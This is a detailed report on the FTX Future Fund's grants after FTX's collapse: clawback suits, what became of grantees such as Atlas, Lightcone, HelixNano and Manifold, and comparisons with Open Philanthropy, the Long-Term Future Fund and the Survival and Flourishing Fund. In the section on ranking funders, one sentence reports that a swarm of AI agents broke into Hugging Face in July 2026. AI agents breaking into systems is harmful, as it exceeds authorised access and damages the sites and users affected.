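The estate had until November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy filing, to bring new clawback claims in the US court. A letter demanding repayment did not extend the deadline. Grantees who had not been sued by then, and had not agreed to give the estate more time, were generally safe from new US claims. Recipients in other countries could be less certain, because local law might allow a longer period.

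The organisations the estate sued included Lightcone Infrastructure, to which the fund's staff had granted $2 million. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) dates the suit to 13 May 2024 and lists Lightcone, a related property company and the FTX Foundation as defendants alongside the Center for Applied Rationality. Lever (2024) reported in *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit* that, two months later, a non-profit in Berkeley asked the court to dismiss a $5 million suit over donations. This was probably the same case. If so, the estate was seeking more than Lightcone's Future Fund grant.

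On 8 November 2024, three days before the second anniversary of the bankruptcy, the estate sued Goodly Labs and Manifold Markets. OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al. v. Manifold Markets Inc* (2024) gives the original claim against Manifold as $508,000. The FTX Recovery Trust took over the estate's lawsuits in early 2025. In July 2025 it added Manifold for Charity, now called Manifund, as a defendant and raised its demand to at least $1,508,000. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reported on 15 September 2026 that the case had moved forward but the sides had not settled.

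The increase of exactly $1 million came eight months after the general deadline, so the trust may have needed to show either that its new claim was closely connected to the original suit or that the parties had agreed to extend the time. Full repayment would take almost 30% of the $5.2 million that Manifund had budgeted for its regranting programme since it began, although Manifold might bear some of the cost.

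By then Manifund was also in trouble for hiring Caroline Ellison, who had recently left prison after serving time for her part in the FTX fraud. It announced the hire in September 2026. In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), Chen gave several reasons for hiring her, including her skills and his belief in redemption. He also felt "a keen debt" to the Future Fund, which had provided Manifold's seed funding. Critics replied that the decision showed poor judgement and could damage other effective altruist organisations.

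Within a day, Chen acknowledged that the reaction might be "lights out" for Manifund. *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (Toon, 2026) reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism then said it would stop giving Manifund a platform through its programmes, for example at recruiting booths. Manifund, one of the main organisations to continue the Future Fund's regranting model, therefore faced both a demand to return FTX money and a loss of support over its connection to FTX.

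The trust lost a dispute over charitable money in January 2026. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former trader whom Bankman-Fried had recruited to help with FTX's giving, wanted to send $650,000 of his bonus to 1Day Sooner. The money was part of what he could claim in the bankruptcy, not a Future Fund grant. Owens ruled that the trust had no credible basis for its objection (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group*, 2026). *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (Sullivan, 2026) reported that the trust also faced sanctions. The trust filed notice of an appeal two days after the ruling (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay*, 2026).

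### The Anthropic stake and the creditors

FTX also owned a stake in Anthropic, the AI company. This was FTX's own investment, separate from the Future Fund's grants for AI safety work, so it should not be counted among the fund's successes. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake in March 2024 for more than $880 million to help repay creditors, as McGrath (2025) reported in *Defunct crypto exchange FTX begins to repay customers*.

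The sale raised more than 12 times the $70 million the estate had collected from non-profits. The sale, a recovery in cryptocurrency prices and the discovery of missing assets together greatly improved creditors' prospects. In February 2025 the estate paid $1.2 billion to customers with claims below $50,000. McGrath reported that total repayments could reach $16.5 billion.

Many customers still ended up with less than if they had kept their cryptocurrency. The estate valued claims at prices from 11 November 2022 and paid them in dollars. A customer with one bitcoin was owed about $17,000, but a bitcoin was worth about $96,000 when repayments began.

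The improved prospects gave recipients another argument against clawbacks. Patel's side argued that the estate had no need to recover more money if creditors were going to be paid in full. In a ruling from the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, Owens called this premature because repayments were at an early stage and some creditors could still expect far less than they were owed. A charity therefore could not rely on the success of the Anthropic sale to end a claim against it.

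### Grantees after the collapse

The missing $90 million immediately affected people who had planned their work around a grant. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had to leave his programme when his FTX funding fell through. "This distant piece of world news and my life suddenly interlocked", he said, as quoted by PYMNTS, citing Reuters. Other university researchers also lost promised funding. According to ABI, some who had been paid tried to return their grants before a court could order them to.

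The fund's former staff had no money to honour the grants. In their resignation letter, Beckstead and colleagues gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity. Open Philanthropy gathered legal resources for charities and invited affected grantees to apply for support.

Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions, less than 1% of the estimated $90 million in unpaid promises. That figure excludes support for organisations, which was recorded separately, so it does not show how much of the lost funding Open Philanthropy replaced.

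## What became of the funded projects

A sample of fourteen grants from the June 2022 update covers all three routes, with five of the largest staff-led grants, four grants from the open call and five regrants. They total about $58.7 million, or 44% of what the fund had committed by then. Choosing them by route and size, before looking at results, avoids screening out failures but doesn't make the sample typical. Beckstead and colleagues had singled out these grants as large, interesting or representative, so most of them probably looked more promising in 2022 than the average grant.

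The table covers the six with a known later history. They were due $47 million, four fifths of the sample's money.

| Recipient and commitment | Purpose | What happened to the money | Later history | Other funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy, $15M | Its own longtermist grantmaking | Amount paid unknown | Still making grants, with plans for 2026 | Donors to its pooled fund |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, about $14M | Conferences, student groups, online resources | Its parent repaid a sum equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022 | Still running programmes in 2026 | Other donors to its parent charities |
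| HelixNano, $10M | Early trials of a Covid-19 vaccine | Amount paid unknown | Registered a first human trial in 2024; results not traced | Not traced |
| Atlas Fellowship, $5M | Scholarships and a summer programme for high school students | Amount paid unknown | Taught 111 fellows in 2022; announced its closure in November 2023 | Open Philanthropy, $8.8M |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, $2M | LessWrong, events and an office | Received about $4M from FTX in all and returned about half | Changed its main project; still operating in 2026 on a smaller budget | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy, private donors |
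| Manifold Markets, $1M | A play-money prediction market | Received seed money; FTX's recovery trust wants at least $1.5M back | Still contesting that claim in September 2026 | Long-Term Future Fund |

The other eight were due about $11.7 million in total. Earlier sections described five of them: Lionel Levine's research at Cornell, SecureBio, Apollo Academic Surveys, Ought's Elicit and the Swift Centre. Non-trivial Pursuits was due $1 million to launch a project helping students plan careers working on the world's most pressing problems. The ML Safety Scholars Program was to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students for nine weeks. AI Impacts, a research group, was due up to $250,000 to repeat a widely cited 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. This report does not trace the later history of these eight, so it counts them as neither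 successes nor failures.

Five of the six traced grants were staff-led, one was a regrant and none came from the open call. Their outcomes therefore provide some evidence about the fund's largest grants, but they can't establish which of its methods found the best projects.

### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship matters for more than its $5 million, because the team named it as a clear example of a massively scalable project. Its founders included Jonas Vollmer and Ashley Lin. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (3 April 2022) announced that the fellowship was offering about 100 talented students from around the world a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme. It listed Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund as the funders.

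The team praised Atlas on 1 July. Atlas had advertised four summer sessions for that year, and only the first, from 12 to 23 June, had ended by then. The team had hardly any results to judge, so it was praising the plan and the people behind it.

The Atlas Fellowship ran five 11-day programmes in 2022 for 111 fellows from 18 countries, according to the website that carries its *November 2023 Update* (2023). Impala's profile of the charity, *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, lists 106 students, four programmes in Berkeley and one in Britain. The counts may differ because a few fellows received the award without attending. Students discussed AI, forecasting, economic history and ways of reasoning about uncertain evidence.

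In 2023 Atlas cut the scholarship from $50,000 to $10,000. It planned to take up to 100 fellows, about as many as the year before, and to give up to 100 finalists $1,000 each. By then its website listed only Open Philanthropy as a funder.

Vollmer announced in November 2023 that Atlas would run no more programmes, and he gave three reasons. He had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, but funders were unlikely to support that. The programme had helped exceptional young people take on ambitious projects "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". He and other staff also thought they could do more good by working on AI safety directly.

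The collapse of FTX is an obvious part of the first reason, but it can't explain the closure alone, because Atlas ran for a year after the bankruptcy on Open Philanthropy's money. If funding had been the only obstacle and Open Philanthropy had been willing to continue, Atlas could have stayed at about 100 students. Vollmer's second reason, that the programme had less effect than he expected, is unusually informative because founders seldom say this in public and he had little to gain from doing so.

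Much of Atlas's capacity to absorb money came from the size of its scholarships, which complicates the claim that it could scale. At $50,000 each, 400 students would have received $20 million a year, enough to reach the fund's bar for a massively scalable project. At the 2023 rate of $10,000, they would have received $4 million. A large award might attract stronger applicants or free a student from part-time work, but an award five times as large is unlikely to make a student five times as effective.

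Within months of launching Atlas, its founders recruited, taught and paid about a hundred students. After two years, they were less impressed with the effects. Atlas never tested growth to hundreds of students, so nobody found out whether later students would have benefited as much as the first hundred.

### Lightcone's grant and its change of direction

Lightcone Infrastructure was already well established in 2022. Habryka, who runs it, said its grants from FTX totaled about $4 million, all received that year. This was twice the sum given in the fund's update. By the time FTX collapsed, Lightcone had spent almost all of the money, mostly on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum (a related site for technical research) and its shared office in Berkeley.

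The fund's money therefore paid for the work it was meant to support, but Lightcone Infrastructure later had to replace much of it. In a late 2024 appeal to donors, Lightcone reported that it had returned around half of what it received and spent another 15% on legal fees. On a total of $4 million, that is about $2 million returned and $600,000 in fees, leaving about $1.4 million. Habryka also wrote that the legal defence had taken most of his energy for a year.

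Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, joined another backer, SFC, in providing $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would pay only half of any later grants recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. The FTX grant had become something like a loan, and Tallinn's money covered a good part of Lightcone's 2022 work.

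After running the office for a year or two, Lightcone made a new campus its main project. It bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million renovating it and opened it as Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and visiting researchers. FTX never gave a grant for the campus, but its staff encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Habryka had not planned for the campus to break even. FTX also covered a $1 million deposit for a property sale that closed on 4 November 2022, one week before the bankruptcy. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned that money.

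Lighthaven attracted more customers than he had expected. In 2024 it cost about $2.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned $1.8 million. The following year it earned about $3.2 million and cost $3.6 million, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's late 2025 appeal. The campus hosted more than 35 programmes and large events in a year.

Lightcone's total annual spending fell from about $8 million to about $3 million. The Future Fund no longer existed, and Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. For several months in 2024, staff worked for about half their usual salaries.

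In late 2025 Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down if it could not raise at least $1.4 million or get firm promises of more. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows donations of $1,457,155 towards a $2 million goal, and Lightcone survived. CinnasVerses, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, quoted a June 2026 LessWrong post that described Lighthaven as a working business with a $20 million mortgage from a philanthropist.

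A project can deliver what its funder paid for and still end up in a weaker position because of who the funder was. Unlike many grantees, Lightcone had wealthy supporters, a large audience and a building that could earn money. A small charity facing the same demand for repayment might not have survived.

### HelixNano's trial

The fund's largest investment in a company was $10 million in HelixNano. The money was meant to support laboratory and animal studies of the company's all-variant Covid-19 vaccine, followed by a Phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people.

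The company did register such a trial. MedPath's page on the HN-0001 vaccine study lists the company's Australian subsidiary as the sponsor and gives a target of 58 participants. The entry on ANZCTR, the region's official trial register, describes a plan to give a single dose to healthy adults aged 18 to 65, in up to five groups. Researchers would then run blood and other safety tests at intervals for 180 days.

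HelixNano registered the third group, planned for 20 participants, separately, and MedPath lists that part as withdrawn. The company submitted the registration on 6 June 2024 and had ethics approval (ANZCTR, 2024). A sponsor can withdraw part of a trial for reasons such as money, recruitment or a change of plan, so the withdrawal alone is not a sign that the vaccine was unsafe.

About two years after the investment, HelixNano had reached the stage the fund wanted to pay for. It is unknown how much of the trial's cost the fund's money covered. A Phase 1 trial is too small to show that a vaccine prevents disease, let alone that it protects against variants that do not yet exist. Testing that would take much larger trials and more money than the fund had promised.

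This project was designed to be slow, so a verdict in 2022 or 2023 would have been premature. With Atlas, by contrast, a single summer was enough to find out whether students came and what they thought of the programme.

### Manifold and a founder drawn into the movement

Manifold Markets was small and young when a regrantor recommended a $1 million investment in it. The company ran play-money markets and was experimenting with impact certificates, which let people buy a share of the credit for a charitable project after it has succeeded.

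In September 2026, Carol and Manifold co-founder Austin Chen said that besides backing Manifold, the fund paid for the retreat that drew Chen into effective altruism and supported the conference where he met his wife.

Among the six traced grants, Chen is the clearest example of someone whom the fund's money brought into the movement and who then started something. But the investment in Manifold may have been the least important part of this, since another funder had already supported the company, whereas the retreat introduced him to people and ideas that shaped his later work. Judging the $1 million grant only by the number of people using Manifold's website would miss that influence.

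Two of the fund's grantees worked together on Manifest, a festival about prediction markets that neither grant's description mentioned. Chen thought of it while walking around Lighthaven during a meetup. Habryka agreed to host it, and Lightcone's staff helped Chen's inexperienced team with the venue, catering and security. Manifest became a recurring event, and Chen's team later organised another conference, The Curve.

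The same connections also led to trouble, because a sense of debt to the fund helped bring Caroline Ellison to Manifund. If the fund deserves some credit for Manifund's good grants, it also bears some responsibility for that trouble.

### Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism

The two largest grants, which together made up about half the sample's money, went to Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which both support other people's work. Both organisations survived. Longview runs a pooled fund that anyone can contribute to, and it planned to make grants in 2026 to organisations it would investigate that year. It says the pooled fund can respond to urgent opportunities within days, a speed the Future Fund also valued. The Centre for Effective Altruism was still running programmes in September 2026.

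Survival is a weak test for organisations of this size and age. It matters more what Longview's recipients did and what people who attended the centre's events went on to do. Outsiders can't tell which grants Longview would have made without FTX's money, because money from different donors can pay for the same kind of work. The centre's parent repaid the FTX estate, so other donors or unspent FTX money ultimately covered the cost.

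### Starting projects, bringing in people, growing

The fund described five of the fourteen grants as launching or running something new: Atlas, Non-trivial, Apollo Academic Surveys, the Swift Centre and the ML Safety Scholars summer course. They were due about $8.7 million, or 15% of the sample's money. Most of the rest was for organisations that already existed, and the fund's biggest grants were mainly meant to expand them.

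Atlas is the only one of these five whose later history is traced, and it lasted less than two years. It would be harsh to judge the fund on that alone, since new projects often fail and a funder that takes risks should expect some closures. Closing Atlas also freed its staff for work they considered more important.

The six traced grants brought in new people. Atlas introduced 111 students from 18 countries to longtermist ideas and other subjects, and Chen became an active funder himself. One regrantor told the fund that their first grant had led someone from the start-up world to found a non-profit. But about 87% of the money in the six grants was for Longview, the Centre for Effective Altruism, HelixNano and Lightcone, none of which depended on finding an unknown founder.

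None of the six best-documented grants produced a project that started small and grew to spend tens of millions of dollars a year. Atlas closed, Lightcone cut its spending by more than half, and HelixNano was still preparing an early trial two years after the investment. Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism were already large enough to receive eight-figure grants. FTX's collapse removed the funder that might have paid for expansion, so this is poor evidence that massively scalable projects do not exist.

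### Would Atlas have happened anyway?

Atlas taught 111 students. It is hard to tell how much the Future Fund added, because that depends on what Atlas would have done without the fund's money, and Atlas had another funder from the start.

Open Philanthropy gave the fellowship $5 million at the beginning, in a grant it dates to March 2022. Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* records that the money went through the Centre for Effective Altruism and paid for scholarships and the summer programme, the same two things the Future Fund's $5 million was for. Open Philanthropy later added $1.8 million. Longterm Wiki's *Atlas Fellowship* dates this addition to December 2022, a month after the bankruptcy, and lists another $2 million in April 2023.

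If all 111 fellows received $50,000 and the programme itself cost $20,000 per student, the 2022 fellowship would have cost about $7.8 million, more than Open Philanthropy's first $5 million. The $20,000 figure is invented to make the possibilities easier to compare. Without the Future Fund, there were at least three ways to deal with the gap.

| Response to the missing money | What Atlas would have offered | What the Future Fund's grant added |
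|---|---|---|
| Take fewer students | About 71 places with $50,000 scholarships | 40 students |
| Offer smaller scholarships | 111 places with scholarships of about $25,000 | $25,000 for each student |
| Ask Open Philanthropy for more | The same programme | About $2.8M of Open Philanthropy's money, free for other grants |

The Future Fund promised half of Atlas's initial money, but it does not deserve half the credit for Atlas in any of the three cases. In the first, its grant gave 40 students an education they would otherwise have missed. In the second, the same students would have come without the grant, which only gave them more money. In the third, the grant made no difference to Atlas but saved Open Philanthropy money, so its effect was on whatever Open Philanthropy did with that money.

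The fellowship's second year gives some support to the middle row. When Atlas had only Open Philanthropy's money, it kept the number of places roughly the same and reduced the scholarship by 80%. Open Philanthropy's two later grants also make the third row more plausible, since they show it was willing to add money. The first row looks least likely, because the Future Fund's team had expected that the best staff-led grants would mostly find funding elsewhere.

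The $50,000 scholarship was the most striking thing about the launch, and a smaller one might have attracted fewer or weaker applicants. The founders might also have been less willing to start without two large backers. Either possibility would increase the fund's share of the credit, but its share would fall if it never paid the full $5 million.

The bankruptcy offers a better way to study how much difference the fund made than most funders get, because it cut off about $90 million in promised grants for a reason unrelated to the quality of the projects. A researcher could compare grantees who received their money before November 2022 with similar grantees who were still waiting for theirs. If most of the unpaid projects went ahead on other funders' money, the fund's contribution was smaller than it looked. The comparison would need care, because some paid grantees later faced demands for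 repayment, and the fund may have approved its early and late grants for different reasons.

Individual projects fared very differently. Atlas continued without FTX, but MIT Media Lab (2022) announced on 16 November 2022 that the Future Fellowship at the lab, which is known for experimental technology, would not be supported in 2023/2024 because of the bankruptcy. The fellowship was to cover students' tuition and living costs and give each $25,000 a year for research on ambitious projects to benefit the long-term future. The announcement is fairly direct evidence that the programme needed the fund's money, at least at that time. Any search for the fund's surviving grantees would miss this project.

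### Sharing out the credit

Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how powerful AI might develop, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The site received more than 9 million views, and the US vice president read the scenario. Lightcone gave itself about 30% of the credit and the AI Futures team and the writer Scott Alexander the other 70%. It made this estimate in a fundraising appeal, so it had an interest in claiming a large share.

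Any credit for the Future Fund would be part of Lightcone's 30%. FTX's last payment arrived in October 2022, and other donors kept the staff employed afterwards. If Lightcone would have had a one in ten chance of breaking up in 2022 without the fund's grants, the fund could claim a tenth of Lightcone's 30%, or 3% of the total. If the grants only paid for a nicer office for a year, the fund's share would be close to zero. The lawsuit that followed also took up time and money that might have gone into similar projects.

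Growth in an organisation's audience has the same problem. LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in 2024, but public interest in AI had also grown, and Habryka noticed that chatbots were sending people to the site. Better software and moderation may have helped keep visitors there, but visitor numbers alone can't show how much each of these contributed.

Surveys can give slightly more direct evidence of how a project affected people. In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed people whose work on global catastrophic risks it considered promising, asking what had helped them get into that work. The first survey came before the Future Fund, so it can't measure the effect of the fund's grants. The second had about 350 respondents, who chose their most important influences from a long list.

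| Influence | Mentions in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | 125 |
| University groups | 90 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 |
| LessWrong, apart from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 40 |
| Lightcone's other work | 15 |

The results favour the general kind of work that the fund paid the Centre for Effective Altruism and Lightcone to do. Habryka then divided the mentions by each project's estimated spending. Lightcone and LessWrong were slightly ahead, with 6.8 mentions per million dollars, compared with 6.4 for 80,000 Hours and 3.6 for the conferences. He called the calculation an abuse of numbers and thought it showed only that Lightcone was competitive.

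One of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers, replying to the appeal, found the method broadly sensible but saw two weaknesses. The surveys reached only people whose careers had gone in the desired direction, so they were a poor way to find anyone the projects had harmed or put off. The method also measured average value, which doesn't show much about what the next donation would achieve. LessWrong's users, for example, write most of its content, so the site might produce much of the same value with less money. The grantmaker guessed that extra money there might lose its effect three to ten times faster than at many other grantees, but called the figure very made up.

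The first of these weaknesses is a form of survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. For example, 100 students might attend a conference, and ten of them might later work on AI safety. If a survey reaches only those ten and eight say the conference was important, the conference appears to have an 80% success rate, but the survey leaves out the other 90 students. It also can't show how many of the eight would otherwise have found the field through a friend or a website.

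Histories of grantees can go wrong in the same way, because surviving organisations have staff who write annual reports, while a closed project may leave only an old web page. Atlas is an exception because its founder published his reasons for closing it. Someone who started from a list of organisations admired in 2026 and checked which ones had received Future Fund money would find many successes and few of the projects that closed.

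### From a finished project to the far future

None of these results was the fund's ultimate aim. One Atlas fellow's account comes about as close to that aim as a case history can. The fellow reported that the programme had inspired them to help develop a proposal for an international agency to verify how countries use AI. The proposal was part of a report for the United Nations office that works on reducing disaster risk.

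The proposal would improve humanity's prospects only if governments adopted something like it, the agency worked, and its inspections prevented a disaster that would otherwise have occurred. If each step had a one in ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. A longtermist could still consider that worthwhile because the benefit would be so large. But interviewing the student could not confirm the one in ten estimate for any step.

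Influence can also be harmful. Lightcone acknowledges in its appeal that the attention to *AI 2027* did not obviously have good consequences, and Habryka thought its predicted dates were too early. Nine million views could equally have improved public understanding or spread mistaken expectations, so a larger audience is evidence that a project mattered but does not show whether it helped.

### Grants too small to trace

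Following the largest grants shows fairly well where most of the money went, but it leaves out most of the recipients, including those who received the 119 grants below $50,000.

Reuters reported in April 2023 that a student in the United States who had received more than $150,000 was trying to return the money (carried by MalaysiaNow, 2023). Judging from online groups, the student believed that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000 each.

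That number is hard to reconcile with the June accounts. If 200 students had received an average of $20,000, the total would have been $4 million, twice the value of all grants below $50,000 at that point. The fund may have made many more small grants over the summer, some students may have been paid by organisations that received larger grants, or the student may have overestimated. Nobody has published a list that would settle the question.

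The effects of such grants are even harder to trace than the payments. A student who spent a summer reading about AI safety might now work in research, government or an unrelated field. Someone who became a researcher might credit a teacher or a friend instead, and might prefer not to mention money from FTX. Through these grants, the fund was also most likely to find people whom larger funders had missed. A small grant at the right time can lead to a great deal, as Manifund's grant to Robert Long did.

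Finding out would require contacting everyone who received a small grant, including those who left the field, and comparing them with applicants whom the fund or its regrantors turned down. Even a low response rate would be informative if researchers could check public career records for the people who did not answer. One or two people could manage this for the 119 recipients as of June 2022, but they would first need the names.

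## How the fund compared with other longtermist funders

In March 2022 Beckstead called the Future Fund's work "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's. In the comments under the launch announcement he wrote with colleagues, he explained that the fund's 10% limit on university overheads followed Open Philanthropy's policy. Open Philanthropy was about four times as large. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it had recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, though this included global health and other causes outside the Future Fund's scope.

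Two readers of the launch announcement disagreed about how the Future Fund would differ from Open Philanthropy. JackM thought Open Philanthropy had neglected very large projects and mostly supported existing organisations, while the Future Fund was publishing ideas for other people to take up. Jonas Vollmer, whose Atlas Fellowship would soon have money from both funders, replied that Open Philanthropy already did these things. He expected the Future Fund to add more people who could find and assess grants, and to experiment with methods such as prizes and regranting. Beckstead agreed that the extra people would help.

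Open Philanthropy's 2022 record mostly supports Vollmer. Open Philanthropy ran several open calls for longtermist work that year and found hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects, while the Future Fund's call led to 69 grants. Inviting the public to apply was therefore not new. The Future Fund's published list of project ideas was more unusual, but it played a major role in only about four of the 69 grants.

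Unlike Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund worked in ten fields without programme officers. It depended on applicants and regrantors for much of what it learned about those fields. In the same year, Open Philanthropy was hiring the first programme officers for three new fields, so that each would have someone who knew it well.

The Future Fund differed most clearly from other longtermist funders in giving regranting budgets to more than 100 individuals, most of whom had other work. Open Philanthropy also delegated grantmaking in 2022, but to organisations that already made grants. Its Regranting Challenge gave $150 million to programmes at these organisations, which was probably more than the Future Fund set aside for regranting.

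### Four funders in 2022

Two smaller funders also supported longtermist projects. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, took donations from anyone and specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. Its managers worked on it a few hours a week alongside other jobs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and other wealthy donors, and uses an unusual method to combine the opinions of several advisers.

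| | Future Fund | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | FTX's founders and executives | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | Donations from the public | Mainly Jaan Tallinn |
| Scale | Over $160M committed by September | Over $650M recommended, all causes | About $9.1M, March 2022 to March 2023 | About $16M |
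| Who decided | Staff, with over 100 regrantors | Specialist staff | Part-time managers | Donors, guided by chosen advisers |
| How projects were found | Open call, regrantors, staff | Staff, open calls | Applications at any time | Applications in rounds |
| Speed | 72 hours for most regrants, two weeks for most of the open call | No comparable figure | Median of 29 days | About three months from deadline to payment |
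| Grant size | Mean $500,000, nearly half below $50,000 | From small grants for individuals to many millions | Mean about $35,000 | No comparable figure |
| Causes | Ten longtermist areas | Global health, farm animals, AI, biosecurity and others | Longtermist, increasingly AI | Wide, but mostly AI |

The figures for the Long-Term Future Fund come from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), written by the fund's departing chair. Those for the Survival and Flourishing Fund come from its own announcements and from a copy of its yearly totals on Longterm Wiki.

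The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants in a year, while Beckstead and colleagues reported 262 grants and investments by the Future Fund after four months. The Long-Term Future Fund gave only 7% as much money. The Future Fund's 110 regrants below $50,000 resembled the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, while its staff-led grants, which averaged $2.9 million, were similar to those Beckstead had worked on at Open Philanthropy. Few funders had tried to make both kinds of grants within a few months.

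The Future Fund's 72-hour approvals overstate its speed because the 72 hours began only when a regrantor submitted a grant, after finding the project and forming a view of it. A fairer comparison is between the Future Fund's open-call applications, which took about two weeks, and the Long-Term Future Fund's applications, which took 29 days. Bergal blamed the Long-Term Future Fund's delays on its structure. Its managers had main jobs elsewhere and no boss to hold them to deadlines, and a switch from three rounds a year to rolling applications had made their workload less predictable. She still thought the switch was a big improvement because it brought in projects that no other funder would have seen.

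Bergal also had trouble recruiting managers. This puzzled one reader, since the Future Fund had signed up so many regrantors. She answered that the two jobs were very different. Regrantors could choose the grants they found most exciting and work on them whenever they liked, while her managers had to read whatever arrived, in theory for at least five hours a week. One researcher, Adam Gleave, left her fund and later became a regrantor at Manifund. Experts with their own budgets therefore put in time that they would not give to an ordinary grants committee. Bergal considered turning her fund into a group of independent regrantors but guessed that it would then miss many good applications from strangers.

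Applicants unknown to the Long-Term Future Fund did not do especially well there either. A former manager commented that the fund had relied heavily on personal networks. It easily supported effective altruists but was much less likely to find promising people outside the movement. Critics blamed the Future Fund's disappointing search for outside founders on its three-week deadline, but the Long-Term Future Fund had a similar problem without a deadline. Its former manager blamed a lack of time to assess unfamiliar people, so outsiders may have applied to both funds and been rejected.

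None of the three smaller funders gave the public a full account of its reasoning. The Future Fund was unusually open about how its methods had performed, but its list of grants had only short descriptions and did not name the regrantors. Bergal stopped requiring the detailed reports that her fund used to publish, because she thought the time was better spent on applications. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 52 grantees, whose grants totalled $1.41 million, had asked to stay off the public record. Of the three, only the Survival and Flourishing Fund let an adviser publicly disown a grant, which it marked with an asterisk.

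### Why nobody can rank them

We can't tell from the records which funder got the most for its money, because each judged itself differently. The Future Fund's staff asked whether they would have made a regrantor's grants themselves. Bergal listed grants that she personally considered great. In an interview with Smith (2026) for *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger pointed to early bets on AI safety that "have aged really well".

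The funders also shared grantees. Manifold Markets is on Bergal's list of great grants, and the Future Fund invested $1 million in it. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund both funded Atlas and Lightcone. If each funder counted such projects as its own successes, adding up their records would count the same achievements more than once. Staff overlapped too. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the Long-Term Future Fund, and she said her experience at the smaller fund had led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to work faster.

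Time is the hardest difference to correct for. One of Berger's examples is Redwood Research, an AI safety group that his organisation helped to start. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. By then Redwood had spent years building its expertise and had received a further $36 million from its main backer. A sceptic could have found little to praise nine months after Redwood's first grant, and the Future Fund never had more than nine months. Berger was also free to pick an example that had turned out well.

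Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because FTX's collapse changed what the other funders did. From November 2022, they received applications from people who had lost Future Fund money and chose among them with less money in the field overall, so their results after that date are partly an effect of the Future Fund's failure.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method is called the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". The name comes from the software, which lets participants simulate where the money would go if donors trusted different advisers. Six advisers, whom the fund calls recommenders, took part in the second round of 2022, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2022). In outline, the method works like this:

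1. Each adviser estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each project. The estimate usually falls as a project gets more money, since its first $100,000 may pay for the person without whom nothing happens.
2. Each donor makes the same kind of estimate about the advisers, deciding how much money to entrust to one before the next dollar would be better in another's hands.
3. The software gives each participant's money to the option they value most, then the next, until it runs out.
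4. If several participants want to support the same project, they split the cost.

A newer platform, Lightcone Commons, uses a simpler version in which people rank projects and say how much each should get. Participants who want the same thing funded pay in proportion to their total budgets (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*).

Suppose Ana has $600,000 to donate and Ben has $300,000. Ana wants one adviser, Chloe, to direct the first $300,000 of her money and another, Dev, to direct the rest. Ben trusts only Dev. Chloe then has $300,000 to allocate, and Dev has $600,000.

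Chloe's first choice is a biosecurity laboratory, up to $200,000, and her second is a course on AI safety, up to $300,000. Dev's first choice is the same course, also up to $300,000, and his second is a forecasting group that could use any amount he has left. Since Dev has twice as much money as Chloe, he pays two thirds of the cost of the course.

| | Laboratory | Course | Forecasting group | Total |
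|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | $200,000 | $100,000 | nothing | $300,000 |
| Dev | nothing | $200,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 | $900,000 |

If Dev had thought the course should get $360,000, the two would still have split the first $300,000 the same way. Dev would have paid the last $60,000 alone, leaving $340,000 for forecasting.

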